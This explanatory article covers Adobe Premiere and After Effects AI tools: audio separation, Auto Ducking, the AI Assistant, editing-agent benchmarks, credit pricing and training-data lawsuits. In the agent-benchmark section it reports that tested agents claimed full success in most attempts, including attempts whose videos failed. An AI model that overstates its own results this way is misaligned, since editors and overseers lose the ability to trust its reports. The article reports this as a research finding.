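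More recent work has made such models much smaller. *TIGER* (2025), by Mohan Xu and colleagues, outperformed TF-GridNet, a leading earlier model, with 94% fewer parameters and 95% fewer calculations. The comparison used EchoSet, a collection of two-speaker mixtures with noise and realistic echoes. Separating two voices may therefore soon be practical on an ordinary editing computer.

### What can still sound wrong

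A separation can score well on average and still contain a second of bad audio. Some of the radio may remain under the baker's words and become noticeable in the pauses. Stray cells that the mask lets through produce a watery chirping, which audio engineers call musical noise. If the mask removes too much, an "s" sounds dull or lisped.

Turning the radio down is often safer than removing it. Suppose the separated parts add up to the original recording. Any error e in the dialogue then appears with the opposite sign in the rest of the sound, r. If d is the true dialogue and the editor multiplies the rest by g, the new mix is

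(d + e) + g · (r − e) = d + g · r + (1 − g) · e

Setting g = 1 cancels the errors and restores the original recording, while g = 0 removes the radio but leaves the whole error. Halving the radio's amplitude also halves the error, and the remaining music helps cover it. Keeping some of the music only helps if the film can use it. Pennington reports that editors can also use the speech tool to remove copyrighted music recorded on location. In that case, they need to remove all of it.

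Speech enhancement changes the voice itself, so it needs restraint too. Adobe's *Enhance audio* (2026), a guide to the similar tool in Firefly's web editor, recommends moderate enhancement for a natural sound. The guide also suggests lowering the music and raising the speech slightly if the music overpowers the speech.

### What listeners have reported

Beier tried the beta of Premiere's new audio tools for Digital Production and found that it worked "remarkably well", especially on crosstalk that was "fixable but annoying". The MAX article gives no details of the recordings, and Beier says difficult location sound still needs a proper listening test. Beier's result is encouraging for a brief interruption like the customer's, but it is little evidence of how the tools would handle a whole conversation in a noisy café.

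Tests of the speech enhancement model are more detailed. ProVideo Coalition compared Adobe's first and second versions with iZotope RX 11, a specialist audio repair package, using stronger settings than normal to make the differences easier to hear. The reviewer could hear a difference between Adobe's versions in every test and found the second impressive throughout. The reviewer thought RX sounded more natural on a recording with common background noise, but preferred Adobe's second version on a poor phone recording, even though it added too much bass.

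In a smaller comparison, Paul Murphy also preferred the second version, then new on the web, to the one in Premiere at the time. Murphy wrote in *Enhance Speech V2*, a forum thread started by yash-lucid (2024), that the web version sounded richer and handled "s" sounds better.

### Keeping confidential recordings offline

Enhance Speech V2 sounds better than V1, but it sends recordings to the cloud. According to Adobe's current instructions, V2 runs as part of Firefly and uses credits. V1 runs entirely on the editor's computer, as does the separation into dialogue, music, ambience and effects.

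In September, Digital Production reported that the new Enhance Audio model ran in the cloud and that only the older Enhance Speech worked offline. Adobe probably changed this before the release. Its notes for 27.0 list Enhance Audio among the features that run faster on computers with certain Nvidia graphics cards, which suggests that the model now runs locally.

For confidential footage, it is safer to set V1, the local version, as the default and check the model on each clip, since Premiere allows exceptions to the default. When Adobe first released V1, it warned that the model did not always work well with overlapping speakers, whispers, loud background music or singing.

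In January 2026, Adobe said that Enhance Speech converted stereo clips to mono and did not support multichannel audio or nested sequences. The conversion would not affect the baker's single-microphone recording, but a stereo recording of the street would lose the separation between left and right. Editors can test a short clip to see whether Enhance Audio still does this.

Separate Crosstalk uses Adobe's Firefly audio service, so V1 cannot separate the baker's and customer's voices offline. A production that cannot upload the recording needs a local program such as SpectraLayers, or a cut that avoids the interruption.

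### Ducking the music under the baker

Suppose the baker's voice is now clean and the editor adds music to the trailer on another track. The music needs to get quieter when the baker speaks and louder again afterward, which editors call ducking. Premiere can do this without separating any sound, because it only has to change the volume of the music clip.

In its guide to Auto Ducking, Freepik gives 12 decibels as an example of a subtle cut and 18 as a more noticeable one. A change of D decibels multiplies the amplitude by 10^(D/20). For a 12-decibel cut, that is

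10^(−12/20) ≈ 0.25

Cutting the music by 12 decibels reduces its amplitude to about a quarter and its power to about a sixteenth. Most people would hear it as a little less than half as loud. An 18-decibel cut reduces the amplitude to about an eighth.

Premiere stores these changes as keyframes, which set the volume at particular times. Each dip normally needs four keyframes, two for the fade down and two for the fade up. If the baker spoke six times in the trailer, the editor would have to place 24 keyframes by hand. Older versions of Auto Ducking could already create them, but the keyframes did not update after later edits.

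Suppose the baker speaks from 5 to 9 seconds and the editor moves the sentence to run from 7 to 11. With the old keyframes, the music still drops at 5 seconds, before anyone speaks, and returns to full volume at 9, while the baker is still talking. The editor used to have to select Generate Keyframes again to fix this.

Premiere now updates the keyframes when clips move. Adobe announced this for the beta in May 2026, where the option is on by default, and said it also works when the editor trims or replaces the speech. According to Adobe's release notes, version 27.0 also responds to added and muted clips. This saves the most work late in an edit, when shortening one sentence can shift everything after it.

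The editor still has to tag the clips. In the earlier version that RedShark News describes, Premiere could duck only clips tagged as music or ambience, and tagging every clip gave the best results. The software also has to detect speech correctly. In June, AndrewTheGreat (2026) complained on Adobe's forum that version 26.2.2 detected gaps in a continuous voiceover and failed to lower the music in places where it should have. Version 27.0 fixed a fault that had changed how the Sensitivity setting behaved in 26.5, but Adobe does not connect the fix to that complaint.

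## The AI Assistant in Premiere and After Effects

Auto Ducking automates one repetitive task. The AI Assistant accepts typed requests for many others, such as renaming clips or adding markers, and can also generate clips.

### From a typed request to a marker

Suppose an editor working on an hour-long interview with a baker types "add a marker wherever the baker talks about flour". In the usual design for AI agents, the program gives a language model this request and a list of functions with the inputs each one needs. The model picks a function and fills in the inputs. The program runs the function and returns the result, and the model either picks the next step or reports that it has finished. Adobe has not published the Assistant's design, but the company's description of it fits this pattern.

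According to Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant FAQs* (2026), the Assistant can read the project's clips, bins, sequences, metadata and transcripts. It also uses Media Intelligence, Premiere's local analysis of the footage. A transcript alone would not be enough to place the marker, because it gives times in the recording and the marker needs a time in the sequence. For a clip at normal speed,

sequence time = start of the clip in the sequence + (time in the recording − first moment used)

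If the baker mentions flour at second 872 of the recording, and a clip that starts at second 860 of the recording is placed 5 seconds into the sequence, the marker belongs at 5 + (872 − 860) = 17 seconds. If the clip uses only seconds 880 to 900, the mention is not in the cut and needs no marker. In Digital Production's *Automation Agent for Premiere* (2026), the developer of a rival tool argues that supplying this kind of context is harder than controlling Premiere.

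The Assistant may ask a clarifying question before it starts. ProVideo Coalition reports that the After Effects version also shows the functions it calls and presents results in lists and tables. In Premiere, the editor can expand a Reasoning section to see how the Assistant interpreted the request, what steps it planned and which tools and models it used. This can reveal a mistake early, such as "flower" instead of "flour" in the transcript.

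Adobe does not name the language model behind the Assistant, referring in its FAQ only to a range of Adobe and partner models. Editors cannot connect their own model. Some of the Assistant's tools run on the editor's computer, while others send media to the cloud. ProVideo Coalition advises editors to assume that anything they type in the chat goes to the cloud.

### Why the changes are easy to undo

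When the Assistant renames forty clips, Premiere stores the new names as if the editor had typed them, so the editor can correct one and keep the rest, or undo them all. In a generated shot of a baker, however, the editor can't move just the baker's left hand, because it isn't a separate item.

Premiere's Assistant panel has an Undo button that reverses the edits from the last exchange. Adobe's instructions for After Effects don't mention an equivalent. Adobe's *Use After Effects AI Assistant* (2026) explains that the normal Undo command reverses one change at a time, so a request that changed forty layers may take many steps to undo.

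Premiere also lets the editor keep working while the Assistant runs, which can make the Assistant's changes harder to undo separately. When the Assistant first appeared, ProVideo Coalition warned that both sets of changes go into the same History list. If the editor trims three clips while the Assistant is adding markers, undoing everything back to the first marker also removes the trims. Saving a copy of the project before a large request avoids the problem.

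Undo reverses only the edits made in Premiere. The Assistant can also write working files, such as captions, to disk, and Adobe does not promise that Undo deletes them.

In Premiere, editors can set the Assistant to ask for permission before every action, only before writing files or generating media, or never. The middle setting suits most work because it allows reversible edits but stops before actions that are harder to reverse or may use the most credits. In After Effects, the Assistant asks before every action by default, and users can switch to automatic approval.

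### Jobs for the Assistant in Premiere

When the public beta began on June 18, Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026) promised help with anything an editor can do in the Project panel or on the timeline. Most of the first examples were preparatory tasks: sorting footage into bins, renaming clips in batches, finding interview questions and assembling a starting point for the edit.

Adobe's current list also includes color labels, transcripts, markers and the reading of slates, the boards that identify each take. The Assistant can build a rough assembly or a stringout, which places selected clips one after another. It can also create captions, reframe shots, make masks and grade color.

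In November, Adobe updated the Assistant so that it can apply effects to every clip in a sequence, track a masked subject through a shot, and adjust color and exposure across a sequence. Creative Bloq's *Adobe Premiere Pro gets an AI agent* gives a first-hand account of a demonstration of all three functions before MAX, but a company demonstration is weak evidence of how they handle difficult footage.

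A mask limits an effect to part of the picture, and tracking moves the mask with the subject. An editor could use a tracked mask to brighten the baker's face as they walk from the window to the oven. The mask may slip onto a loaf when the baker bends down, so someone has to play the shot to check it.

Color requests need precise wording. Suppose the interview has an average brightness of 40 out of 100 and the street shot has 60. Adding 10 to both brightens the sequence but keeps the 20-point difference between the shots, so an editor who wants them to match has to ask for that.

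The editor can save instructions, such as a studio's naming rules, as a custom skill for jobs that come up often. The Assistant also accepts text files, PDFs and PNG or JPG images as references, so it can use a script or production notes.

Adobe documents several limits. The Assistant works only with the media already in the project and what the editor gives it. It will not open panels or rearrange the workspace. Conversations stay with the project where they took place, and editors cannot share them across a team.

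The Assistant also has limited control over other companies' effects. Digital Anarchy's *Adobe Premiere Pro's AI Assistant + Beauty Box* reports that the Assistant correctly identified the purpose of the company's skin-smoothing plug-in and recommended suitable settings, but could not click the plug-in's Analyze Frame button. Editors who rely on plug-ins will probably have to do some steps by hand.

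### After Effects and the scripts behind the motion

An After Effects project consists of compositions, which are roughly equivalent to Premiere's sequences. Each composition contains layers, which can include other compositions, called pre-comps. A title sequence can easily grow to hundreds of layers with names like "Shape Layer 47", and another artist may have to take it over without notes.

The Assistant can review a project, propose a new structure and carry it out once the artist approves. It works on the whole project, not just the open composition. Adobe says it can also rename items and update the expressions that refer to them.

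An expression is a short script, usually in JavaScript, that computes a property such as a layer's position or rotation. After Effects reruns it as the animation plays. The other main way to animate is with keyframes, as in Auto Ducking, where the program fills in the values between them. Keyframes suit a single movement, while an expression can make a photo shake for ten minutes without any.

Suppose the baker's film opens with photos of the bakery that shake slightly, as if someone had moved them by hand between exposures. The artist adds a layer named "Controls" with three sliders and puts this expression on each photo's position:

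```
const controls = thisComp.layer("Controls");
const rate = controls.effect("Frame rate")("Slider").value;
const frequency = controls.effect("Frequency")("Slider").value;
const amount = controls.effect("Amount")("Slider").value;
posterizeTime(rate);
wiggle(frequency, amount);
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the layer named "Controls" in the same composition |
| 2 | Reads how many times per second the photo may change position |
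| 3 | Reads roughly how many shakes there should be per second |
| 4 | Reads how far the photo may move, in pixels |
| 5 | Makes the expression update only at the chosen frame rate |
| 6 | Adds a random, wandering movement to the photo's position |

Line 5 creates the stop-motion look. In a composition at 24 frames per second, a setting of 12 holds each position for two frames, so the photo jumps instead of gliding. With a frequency of 4, the photo takes about three positions per shake, and an amount of 15 moves it up to about 15 pixels from its original position. The artist can change any of these settings with a slider, without editing the script.

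The Assistant can write an expression from a description, explain an existing one or find out why one fails. In Adobe's press demonstration, Jason Druss used a single prompt to build a 1990s-style collage from a Photoshop file. ProVideo Coalition reports that the Assistant wrote expressions for six photo-frame pre-comps, added sliders for settings including wiggle amount, frame rate, stack spread and path messiness, and explained the settings in a table.

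The Assistant sometimes uses keyframes instead of expressions. ProVideo Coalition quotes Justin Serran, who asked for a bouncing ball and got one built from keyframes about 40 seconds later. He then asked for wobble and rotation, and the Assistant connected those to sliders.

### A script that runs and is still wrong

If someone deletes the "Controls" layer, After Effects reports an error and the artist knows where to look. After Effects cannot detect a script that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Digital Production advises artists to check whether a rig's dependencies are correct and whether it still works when the timing changes.

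The script above has one such trap. If keyframes slide a photo into place, line 5 also makes that movement update 12 times per second, so it stutters along with the shake. That may suit a collage, but not a photo that should glide in smoothly and start shaking once it stops.

The frame rate slider can also produce an uneven rhythm. At 10 updates per second in a 24-frames-per-second composition, each position should last 2.4 frames. Since a frame cannot be split, the photo holds its positions for 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 frames. Settings of 8 or 12 avoid this because they divide 24 exactly.

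Timing changes can be harder to spot. Suppose the photo appears after one second and should shake for two, and the last line is

```
time < 3 ? wiggle(frequency, amount) : value;
```

This expression shakes the photo until the three-second mark and then leaves it still. If the artist later moves the photo to start at two seconds, it shakes for only one second. Replacing "time < 3" with "time - inPoint < 2" makes the photo shake for its first two seconds, wherever it starts on the timeline.

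Copying the rig can also break the connection between the photos. If every pre-comp gets its own "Controls" layer, all six scripts run, but each slider moves only one photo. Artists can catch most of these faults by moving every slider to its extremes, shifting a layer in time and playing the result.

### How often agents succeed

There seems to be no independent test of how often Adobe's Assistant completes a request correctly in either program. Individual reports are less useful for judging reliability. For example, *AI assistant fails on every prompt in Premiere Pro beta* (Guennady30468893fu2p, 2026) describes a build that returned an error for even simple requests. An Adobe community manager asked whether the user's cloud storage was full, so the cause may have had little to do with the Assistant's ability to edit.

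Research on other agents gives some idea of what to expect. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) gave 16 agents 56 editing jobs, each with a brief and raw material. An agent succeeded if it delivered a finished video that met the brief and matched the quality of a professional edit. AI judges assessed the quality, using a threshold set from 2,582 blind judgments by 43 video editors.

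The best agent completed 15 of the 56 jobs, or 26.8%, and the average was 14.0%. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took part with different tools:

| How GPT-6 Astra worked | Met every requirement except quality | Completed the job | Editors preferred its edit or saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and command-line tools | 48 of 56 | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| The same, with written editing advice | 52 of 56 | 26.8% | 24.4% |
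| Mouse and keyboard in DaVinci Resolve | 35 of 56 | 3.6% | 8.2% |

The advice was 1,909 words of general editing guidance, much like a long custom skill. It may have helped, but the difference was only three jobs and could be chance.

Of the 771 unsuccessful attempts, 562 failed only on quality. Agents changed shots 28% less often than the professional edits did. They mostly examined footage as still frames and transcripts, so an agent can check that the baker says the right words but may miss a pause that is too long.

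The agents claimed full success in 93% of all attempts and in 95.5% of attempts whose video failed a test, so their claims were not a reliable sign of success. Gupta and colleagues did not test Adobe's Assistant, but editors should not treat its claim of success as a quality check.

Producing a finished commercial is also a much harder job than sorting clips. *CutVerse* (Hu, Guo et al., 2026) tested five models on smaller jobs in seven creative programs, which the models could operate only by mouse and keyboard. The best success rate was 66.0% in Premiere and 57.7% in After Effects. The best model completed 71.9% of jobs in importing and organizing media, 58.6% in effects and visual adjustments, and 38.1% in masking and tracking.

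*CutVerse* reports a success rate of 36.0% in its abstract. That figure matches the average of all five models on the core editing tasks, which exclude easier work such as exporting a file. The two best models scored 50.4% and 45.1% on those tasks.

Long jobs are difficult partly because errors accumulate. The average job took about 19 steps. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability

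0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.68

With five steps, the result would be 0.90. Adobe's Assistant has an advantage because one function call can replace several clicks and drags. It also avoids some of the errors that Hu and colleagues observed, such as missing a small target on the timeline or clicking repeatedly because the screen did not visibly change. It can still choose the wrong function or clip.

*CutVerse* tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones probably do better. The results still support giving the Assistant jobs that are quick to check. An editor can scan forty clip names in a minute, but has to go back through the footage to see whether the Assistant left a better take out of a rough cut.

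### Opening projects to Claude and ChatGPT

Adobe also plans to let other companies' agents work in its programs through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the protocol in 2024.

MCP is a common format for connecting AI agents to programs and data. A program, or an add-on for it, runs a server that lists the available functions, what they do and what inputs they need. A compatible agent reads the list, calls a function and gets the result back. Each agent and each program needs to support the format only once, so connecting 5 agents to 20 programs takes 25 implementations instead of the 100 separate connections it could take without a common format.

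Automation Agent, the rival tool that Digital Production describes, already connects Claude or OpenAI's Codex to an open Premiere project this way, and was in private beta in September. The agent can inspect the project without changing it, validate an action, carry it out and examine the result before continuing. Users can restrict it to one bin, so that a mistake while correcting transcripts cannot affect the rest of the project.

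The tool can also turn a successful session into a saved script. In the developer's own test on one 45-minute interview, proofreading the transcript took five to six minutes with a live agent and about two and a half with a saved script that used the model only to find errors. The difference makes sense because the agent no longer has to work out how to collect and replace the text each time. Adobe's custom skills, by contrast, save instructions that the Assistant still has to interpret.

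Adobe's version will cover Premiere, After Effects, Photoshop and Illustrator. The agent will change the native project files on the user's computer, so bins, sequences and layers will stay editable. If it also has access to Google Drive and Slack, it could take a brief from a document, work on the project and send the result to colleagues.

This goes further than the connector Adobe launched for Claude in April, which let users edit photos in a batch inside Claude and download the results to continue in their usual programs (Adobe, 2026). With the new connection, the agent would work in the project itself.

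"Local" refers only to where the agent edits the files. If the editor uses the cloud version of Claude or ChatGPT, any transcript or project information the agent reads is still sent to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. A studio that has approved Adobe's cloud services may therefore need to decide separately whether to approve each outside agent.

Stout reports that the connections will reach Creative Cloud customers in early 2027. *« Vous restez notre client »* (Guyot, 2026), based on an interview with Adobe's Ely Greenfield, specifies that Adobe plans a private beta for that time, so most editors may have to wait longer.

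DaVinci Resolve, a competing editing program from Blackmagic Design, added AI assistants before Adobe did. Motion Media's *DaVinci Resolve 21.1 Adds AI Assistants, MCP Support, New Fusion Tools* reports that the Studio edition now supports MCP and works with Claude, Claude Code and ChatGPT Codex. The update came out in September, the same week as Adobe's. AV Technology's *DaVinci Resolve Update* (2026) lists organizing media and batch rendering among the tasks the agents can do.

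The agent with the 3.6% success rate in *Timeline-Bench* used the free edition of Resolve and had to find every control on the screen, so that figure does not apply to this connection. An agent with direct access to Resolve's functions should make fewer mechanical mistakes, but it would still have to judge which take of the baker's story is best.

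## What generation costs and which plans allow it

Adobe deducts generative credits from the subscription whether the editor generates the baker's missing shot from the task bar or asks the Assistant for it. Five seconds of 1080p video can use 75 credits or 900, depending on the model, and some subscribers get only 25 credits a month.

Adobe divides its AI features into standard and premium. A standard feature, such as Generative Fill in Photoshop, usually costs one credit. The video and sound generators in Premiere are premium features, as is anything that uses a partner model.

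### Monthly allowances

Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, updated on November 27, 2026, gives these allowances for plans that include Premiere:

| Plan | Credits per month | Premium features |
|---|---|---|
| Premiere only, bought since June 17, 2025 | 25 | Yes |
| Premiere only, bought earlier | 500 | Yes |
| Creative Cloud Standard | 25 | Yes |
| Creative Cloud Pro, for individuals or teams | 4,000 | Yes |
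| Premiere only, for teams | 25, or 500 if bought before June 17, 2025 | No |
| Premiere only, for teams, with Adobe Stock | 700 | No |
| Premiere only, for enterprises (Editions 4 and 5) | 700 | Yes |
| Creative Cloud for enterprise, Edition 4 | 4,000, or 8,000 with Premium Stock | Yes |
| Creative Cloud for enterprise, Edition 5 | 8,000 | Yes |
| Most education plans | 250 to 1,000 | Only with Higher Education Pro Plus |

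In April, Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ* excluded individual Premiere-only and Creative Cloud Standard subscribers from premium features. They now have access, but newer Premiere-only subscribers still get only 25 credits. That is enough for two sound effects or a minute of music, but not for a soundscape or a five-second video. Plans without premium features include a few free trials, which currently cover two videos.

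Unused credits expire at the end of the monthly cycle. Members of a team cannot share their allowances, although some enterprise customers can buy a common pool that users draw on after their own credits run out.

Adobe deducts credits when a generation starts. If the generation fails for a technical reason, such as a timeout, Adobe normally refunds the credits within minutes, or within 24 hours in rare cases. It does not promise a refund for a finished clip with visual errors, such as a person with three hands.

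### Buying more credits

A subscriber who runs out can wait for the next cycle, upgrade or buy a monthly add-on. Business customers have to contact their account manager or reseller. In late November 2026, Adobe's *Credit add-on plans* listed these US prices:

| Credits per month | Price per month | Price per 1,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $9.99 | $5.00 |
| 7,000 | $29.99 | $4.28 |
| 10,000 | $49.99 | $5.00 |

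The 7,000-credit plan is the best value, and the largest of the three plans has no volume discount. Adobe also offers 50,000 credits a month.

An add-on can be cheaper than moving to Creative Cloud Pro. CostBench's *All Adobe Creative Cloud Plans & Pricing*, a third-party comparison from August, lists monthly prices of $22.99 for a single program, $54.99 for Creative Cloud Standard and $69.99 for Pro, all with an annual commitment. At those prices, Premiere with the 7,000-credit add-on costs $52.98 a month, $17 less than Pro, and includes 3,025 more credits. For someone who already pays for Standard, Pro is the better deal because it adds 3,975 credits for $15 more a month.

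Adobe advertises 2,000 credits as enough for "up to 20 five-second videos", or 100 credits each. That is the rate for Adobe's own video model at 540p. At 1080p, the same model costs 500 credits for five seconds, so 2,000 credits cover four videos. In *Firefly PRO charging me 500 credits to create image to video* (2025), a new subscriber with 7,000 credits expected 70 videos and asked why each one cost 500. Another user pointed to the higher rate for 1080p.

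### What each model costs

The next table gives rates for the models that Adobe lists for video in Premiere, in credits per second except in the last column. It combines Adobe's rates for its own model with those on its list of partner models, which Adobe updated on December 4. Premiere may not offer every resolution in the table.

| Model | Below 720p | 720p | 1080p | 4K | Five seconds at 1080p |
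|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | – | – | 15 | – | 75 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | – | 20 | 20 | – | 100 |
| Kling 3.0, silent | – | 20 | 25 | – | 125 |
| Kling 3.0, with sound | – | 25 | 35 | – | 175 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | – | 20–30 | 25–40 | – | 125–200 |
| Veo 3.1 | – | 50 | 50 | – | 250 |
| Luma Ray3.14 | 10–25 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 400 |
| Firefly Video | 20 | 50 | 100 | – | 500 |
| Luma Ray2 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 500 |
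| Luma Ray3 | 25–75 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 625 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40 | 90 | 180 | – | 900 |
| Luma Ray3.14 HDR | 30–75 | 120 | 240 | 275 | 1,200 |

Adobe omits the words "per second" from the rates for Ray3.14 and its HDR version. The table lists them as per-second rates, an assumption based on the rates for Luma's other models. Adobe gives no rate for Gemini Omni Flash, the remaining model on Premiere's list. Its successor in Firefly, version 1.2, costs 35 credits per second at 720p.

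Some of these prices may not last. Adobe describes its rates for both Veo models and for Ray3.14 as temporary.

An editor may also have to pay for more footage than the edit needs. Veo 3.1 accepts free reference frames only for eight-second clips, so using them to fill a four-second gap costs 8 × 50 = 400 credits, half of them for footage the editor will cut.

Sound is much cheaper. Generative Extend, by contrast, can cost more for two seconds than some models charge for a whole new clip:

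| Tool | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Sound Effects | 10 credits per generation | One request for the dough slap: 10 |
| Generate Soundscape | 30 credits per generation | One request for the bakery scene: 30 |
| Generate Music | 20 credits per minute | A 30-second trailer: 10, if Adobe charges for half a minute |
| Enhance Audio | 2 credits per minute | An hour-long interview: 120 |
| Separate Crosstalk | 1 credit per second | Ten seconds of interruption: 10; the whole hour: 3,600 |
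| Generative Extend at 1080p, 24 fps | 100 credits per second | Two extra seconds: 200 |

The charge for Enhance Audio probably applies only to speech enhancement with V2, the cloud version.

The task bar shows the cost before the editor clicks Generate and updates it when the settings change. For example, switching a five-second Kling 3.0 clip at 1080p from silent to sound should raise the figure from 125 to 175. The user's profile shows the remaining balance.

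### The cost of a usable clip

The task bar shows the price of one attempt, but an editor may need several. ProVideo Coalition's reviewer found it easy to use up credits just to get a usable clip. A subscriber with 4,000 credits a month makes the same complaint in *Reassessing generative credit costs for Firefly video to drive adoption*, a post on Adobe's forum, and argues that the pricing is based on a higher success rate than the model achieves.

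Let c be the cost of one attempt and p the chance that its result is usable. The editor pays c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the editor is back at the start, facing the same average cost, E, again:

E = c + (1 − p) · E, so E = c / p

No one has published a reliable value of p for Premiere. The table uses a p of one in four as an example, with five-second clips at 1080p and a price of half a cent per credit.

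| | Kling 2.5 Turbo | Firefly Video | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75 credits | 500 credits | 900 credits |
| Average per usable clip | 300 credits | 2,000 credits | 3,600 credits |
| Average price | $1.50 | $10 | $18 |
| Usable clips from 4,000 credits, on average | About 13 | 2 | About 1 |

A single shot can use many more credits than the average. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of producing a usable clip, about 10% of shots would still have none after eight attempts (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). Eight attempts with Seedance cost 7,200 credits, nearly twice the monthly allowance of Creative Cloud Pro.

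The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But if a model cannot spell the name over the bakery door, it will probably fail every time. If half the shots have a 40% chance per attempt and the other half 10%, the average chance is still 25%, but the easy shots need an average of 2.5 attempts and the hard ones 10. The overall average is then 6.25 attempts instead of 4, which raises the cost with Kling from 300 credits to about 469. An editor who learns from each failure and improves the prompt may need fewer attempts than the formula predicts. It makes sense to set a credit limit in advance and change the model or the idea when it is reached.

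Seedance 2.0 did better than the Kling models in the blind votes, so it may well produce usable clips more often. But one attempt costs as many credits as 12 attempts with Kling 2.5 Turbo, so Seedance could only cost less per usable clip if fewer than one in 12 Kling clips were usable.

The editor's time changes this comparison. If each attempt takes three minutes of work at $50 an hour, it adds $2.50. An attempt then costs about $2.88 with Kling and $7 with Seedance. A usable clip from Kling costs about $11.50, which Seedance would match if about 61% of its clips were usable, a high rate but possible for an easy shot.

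### Compared with a stock clip

Unlike generated video, stock footage can be watched before buying. Its price depends on the library, the license and whether the buyer has a subscription. If a clip cost $50, the same money would pay for 133 attempts with Kling 2.5 Turbo or 11 with Seedance 2.0. If the editor's time is included, it would cover 17 attempts with Kling or 7 with Seedance.

At that price, generation is cheaper on average if more than about 6% of Kling clips or 14% of Seedance clips are usable. Including the time it takes to search a stock library would favor generation further. But if the production already has a stock subscription with downloads to spare, the next clip costs nothing extra, and generation is cheaper only if it costs less than the time spent searching.

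The choice between stock and generated footage also depends on the shot. A stock library probably has plenty of clips of hands kneading dough, and using one avoids the risk of generating a hand with extra fingers. But the library is unlikely to have this baker's street from a particular angle. Credits for Adobe Stock, the company's own library, are separate from generative credits, so an editor can't use leftover stock credits to generate a clip.

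### Models that were closed to businesses

On September 11, three days after the update, Adobe still limited five video models to individual users: Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.0 Fast, Kling 2.5 Turbo, Kling 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni. Adobe said it was conducting additional reviews "to responsibly enable third-party models for business use".

Adobe did not specify what the reviews covered, but data handling may have been one of the concerns. All five models come from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kuaishou, and Adobe separately disclosed that using Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 or Kling 3.0 Omni sent prompts and reference files to the developer.

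Adobe had removed the restriction from its list of partner models by November 10, and the list still omitted it on December 4. The restriction covered the cheapest models in Premiere, which Adobe has probably now opened to business plans. A company may still block them, because administrators on several enterprise plans can choose which models each user may select. Indemnity also depends on the plan.

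A subscription bought directly from Kling or Luma does not reduce the cost of using their models in Premiere, which still takes Adobe credits. Special terms that a company has negotiated with a model's developer do not apply in Premiere either. Adobe treats partner models as part of its own service, so its enterprise agreement covers their use.

### Paying for the Assistant

In July, Adobe gave users a free daily allowance for its AI Assistants "for a limited time". The allowance no longer applies to Premiere's Assistant. According to Adobe's November 20 instructions, using the Assistant consumes credits, and generating video or sound with it consumes additional credits.

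Paid subscribers probably began using credits for certain Assistant actions in Premiere on October 1. Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* gives that start date for the web version, with introductory rates that may change, and Adobe gives no separate date for Premiere. Adobe also doesn't publish a list of credit rates for the Assistant's actions, although the FAQ shows an example in which editing a portrait used five credits. At that rate, a subscriber with 25 credits a month could make five such requests.

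Unlike the task bar, the Assistant shows its credit use only after it responds, when the editor hovers over the credit icon. It chooses the video model unless the request names one, so "Generate a five-second shot of the street" could use far more credits than the editor expects. Adding "use Kling 2.5 Turbo at 1080p" limits the generation itself to 75 credits. The editor can try a new kind of request on three clips and check the charge before asking the Assistant to process three hundred.

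## Rights, training data and labelling

A bakery that commissions a film with a generated shot needs to know what Adobe trained the model on, whether the shot infringes anyone's rights, who pays if someone sues, and whether anyone owns the shot. Adobe calls its Firefly models "commercially safe", a term that covers all four of these separate questions.

Adobe's short definition of commercial safety, in *Commercially safe creative AI*, is mostly about training. The company says it trains Firefly only on content it has permission or rights to use, and not on customers' content or content mined from the web.

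### Firefly's training data

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires, is the most detailed account of the training data. It covers Firefly Video Model 2, which Adobe released in the EU on August 20. Because that was 19 days before the Premiere update, it is the most likely model behind Premiere's Firefly Video option.

Adobe trained the model on more than a billion images and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video. The material included stock footage, datasets bought from licensors and openly licensed images. Production teams around the world also filmed new footage for Adobe under license, and Adobe generated some of the data with AI.

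Some of the images came from websites. Adobe says it searched museum, educational and photo-hosting sites for works that were in the public domain or that their owners had released for any use, and that it did not crawl the web. This is much more selective than crawling, but it depends on accurate labels. If someone uploads another person's photo and marks it as free to use, Adobe could collect it without the photographer's consent.

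The AI-generated data has been more controversial. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, a rival image generator. Contributors had uploaded the AI-generated images to Adobe Stock. Adobe replied that such images were a small part of the training data and that it moderated all submissions to the library.

The contributors could license the pictures they uploaded, but not the artists' work used to train Midjourney. This weakens Adobe's claim that it built Firefly with creators' permission. It is less clearly a legal problem for an editor, because a picture normally infringes copyright only if it resembles a particular protected work.

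Adobe says the synthetic data for the new video model came from Firefly Image Model 5, internal Adobe models and vendors' own tools. It does not name the vendors' models, say what they were trained on or give the synthetic share of the training data. A separate document, Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers Firefly Image Model 5. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed the disclosure for Adobe's image model rather than the training images, and called the document "generally high-quality" despite a missing field.

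### The lawsuits and the models they concern

Authors have filed several suits over Adobe's training data. The best-known ones concern SlimLM rather than Firefly. SlimLM is a family of small language models for working with documents.

| Case | Filed | Model | Main allegation | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon v. Adobe | December 16, 2025 | SlimLM | Adobe trained on pirated books | Adobe has answered the consolidated complaint; listed as pending on August 31, 2026 |
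| Kleiner v. Adobe | February 9, 2026 | SlimLM | Adobe used pirated books in the RedPajama and Common Crawl datasets | Before the same judge as Lyon; listed as pending on August 31 |
| Tanzer v. Adobe | May 2026 | One or more Adobe models trained on text | Adobe used SlimPajama, a dataset linked to pirated books | Listed as pending on August 31 |
| Dorcus v. Adobe | May 14, 2026 | Firefly's voice models | Adobe took people's voiceprints without consent | Complaint filed |

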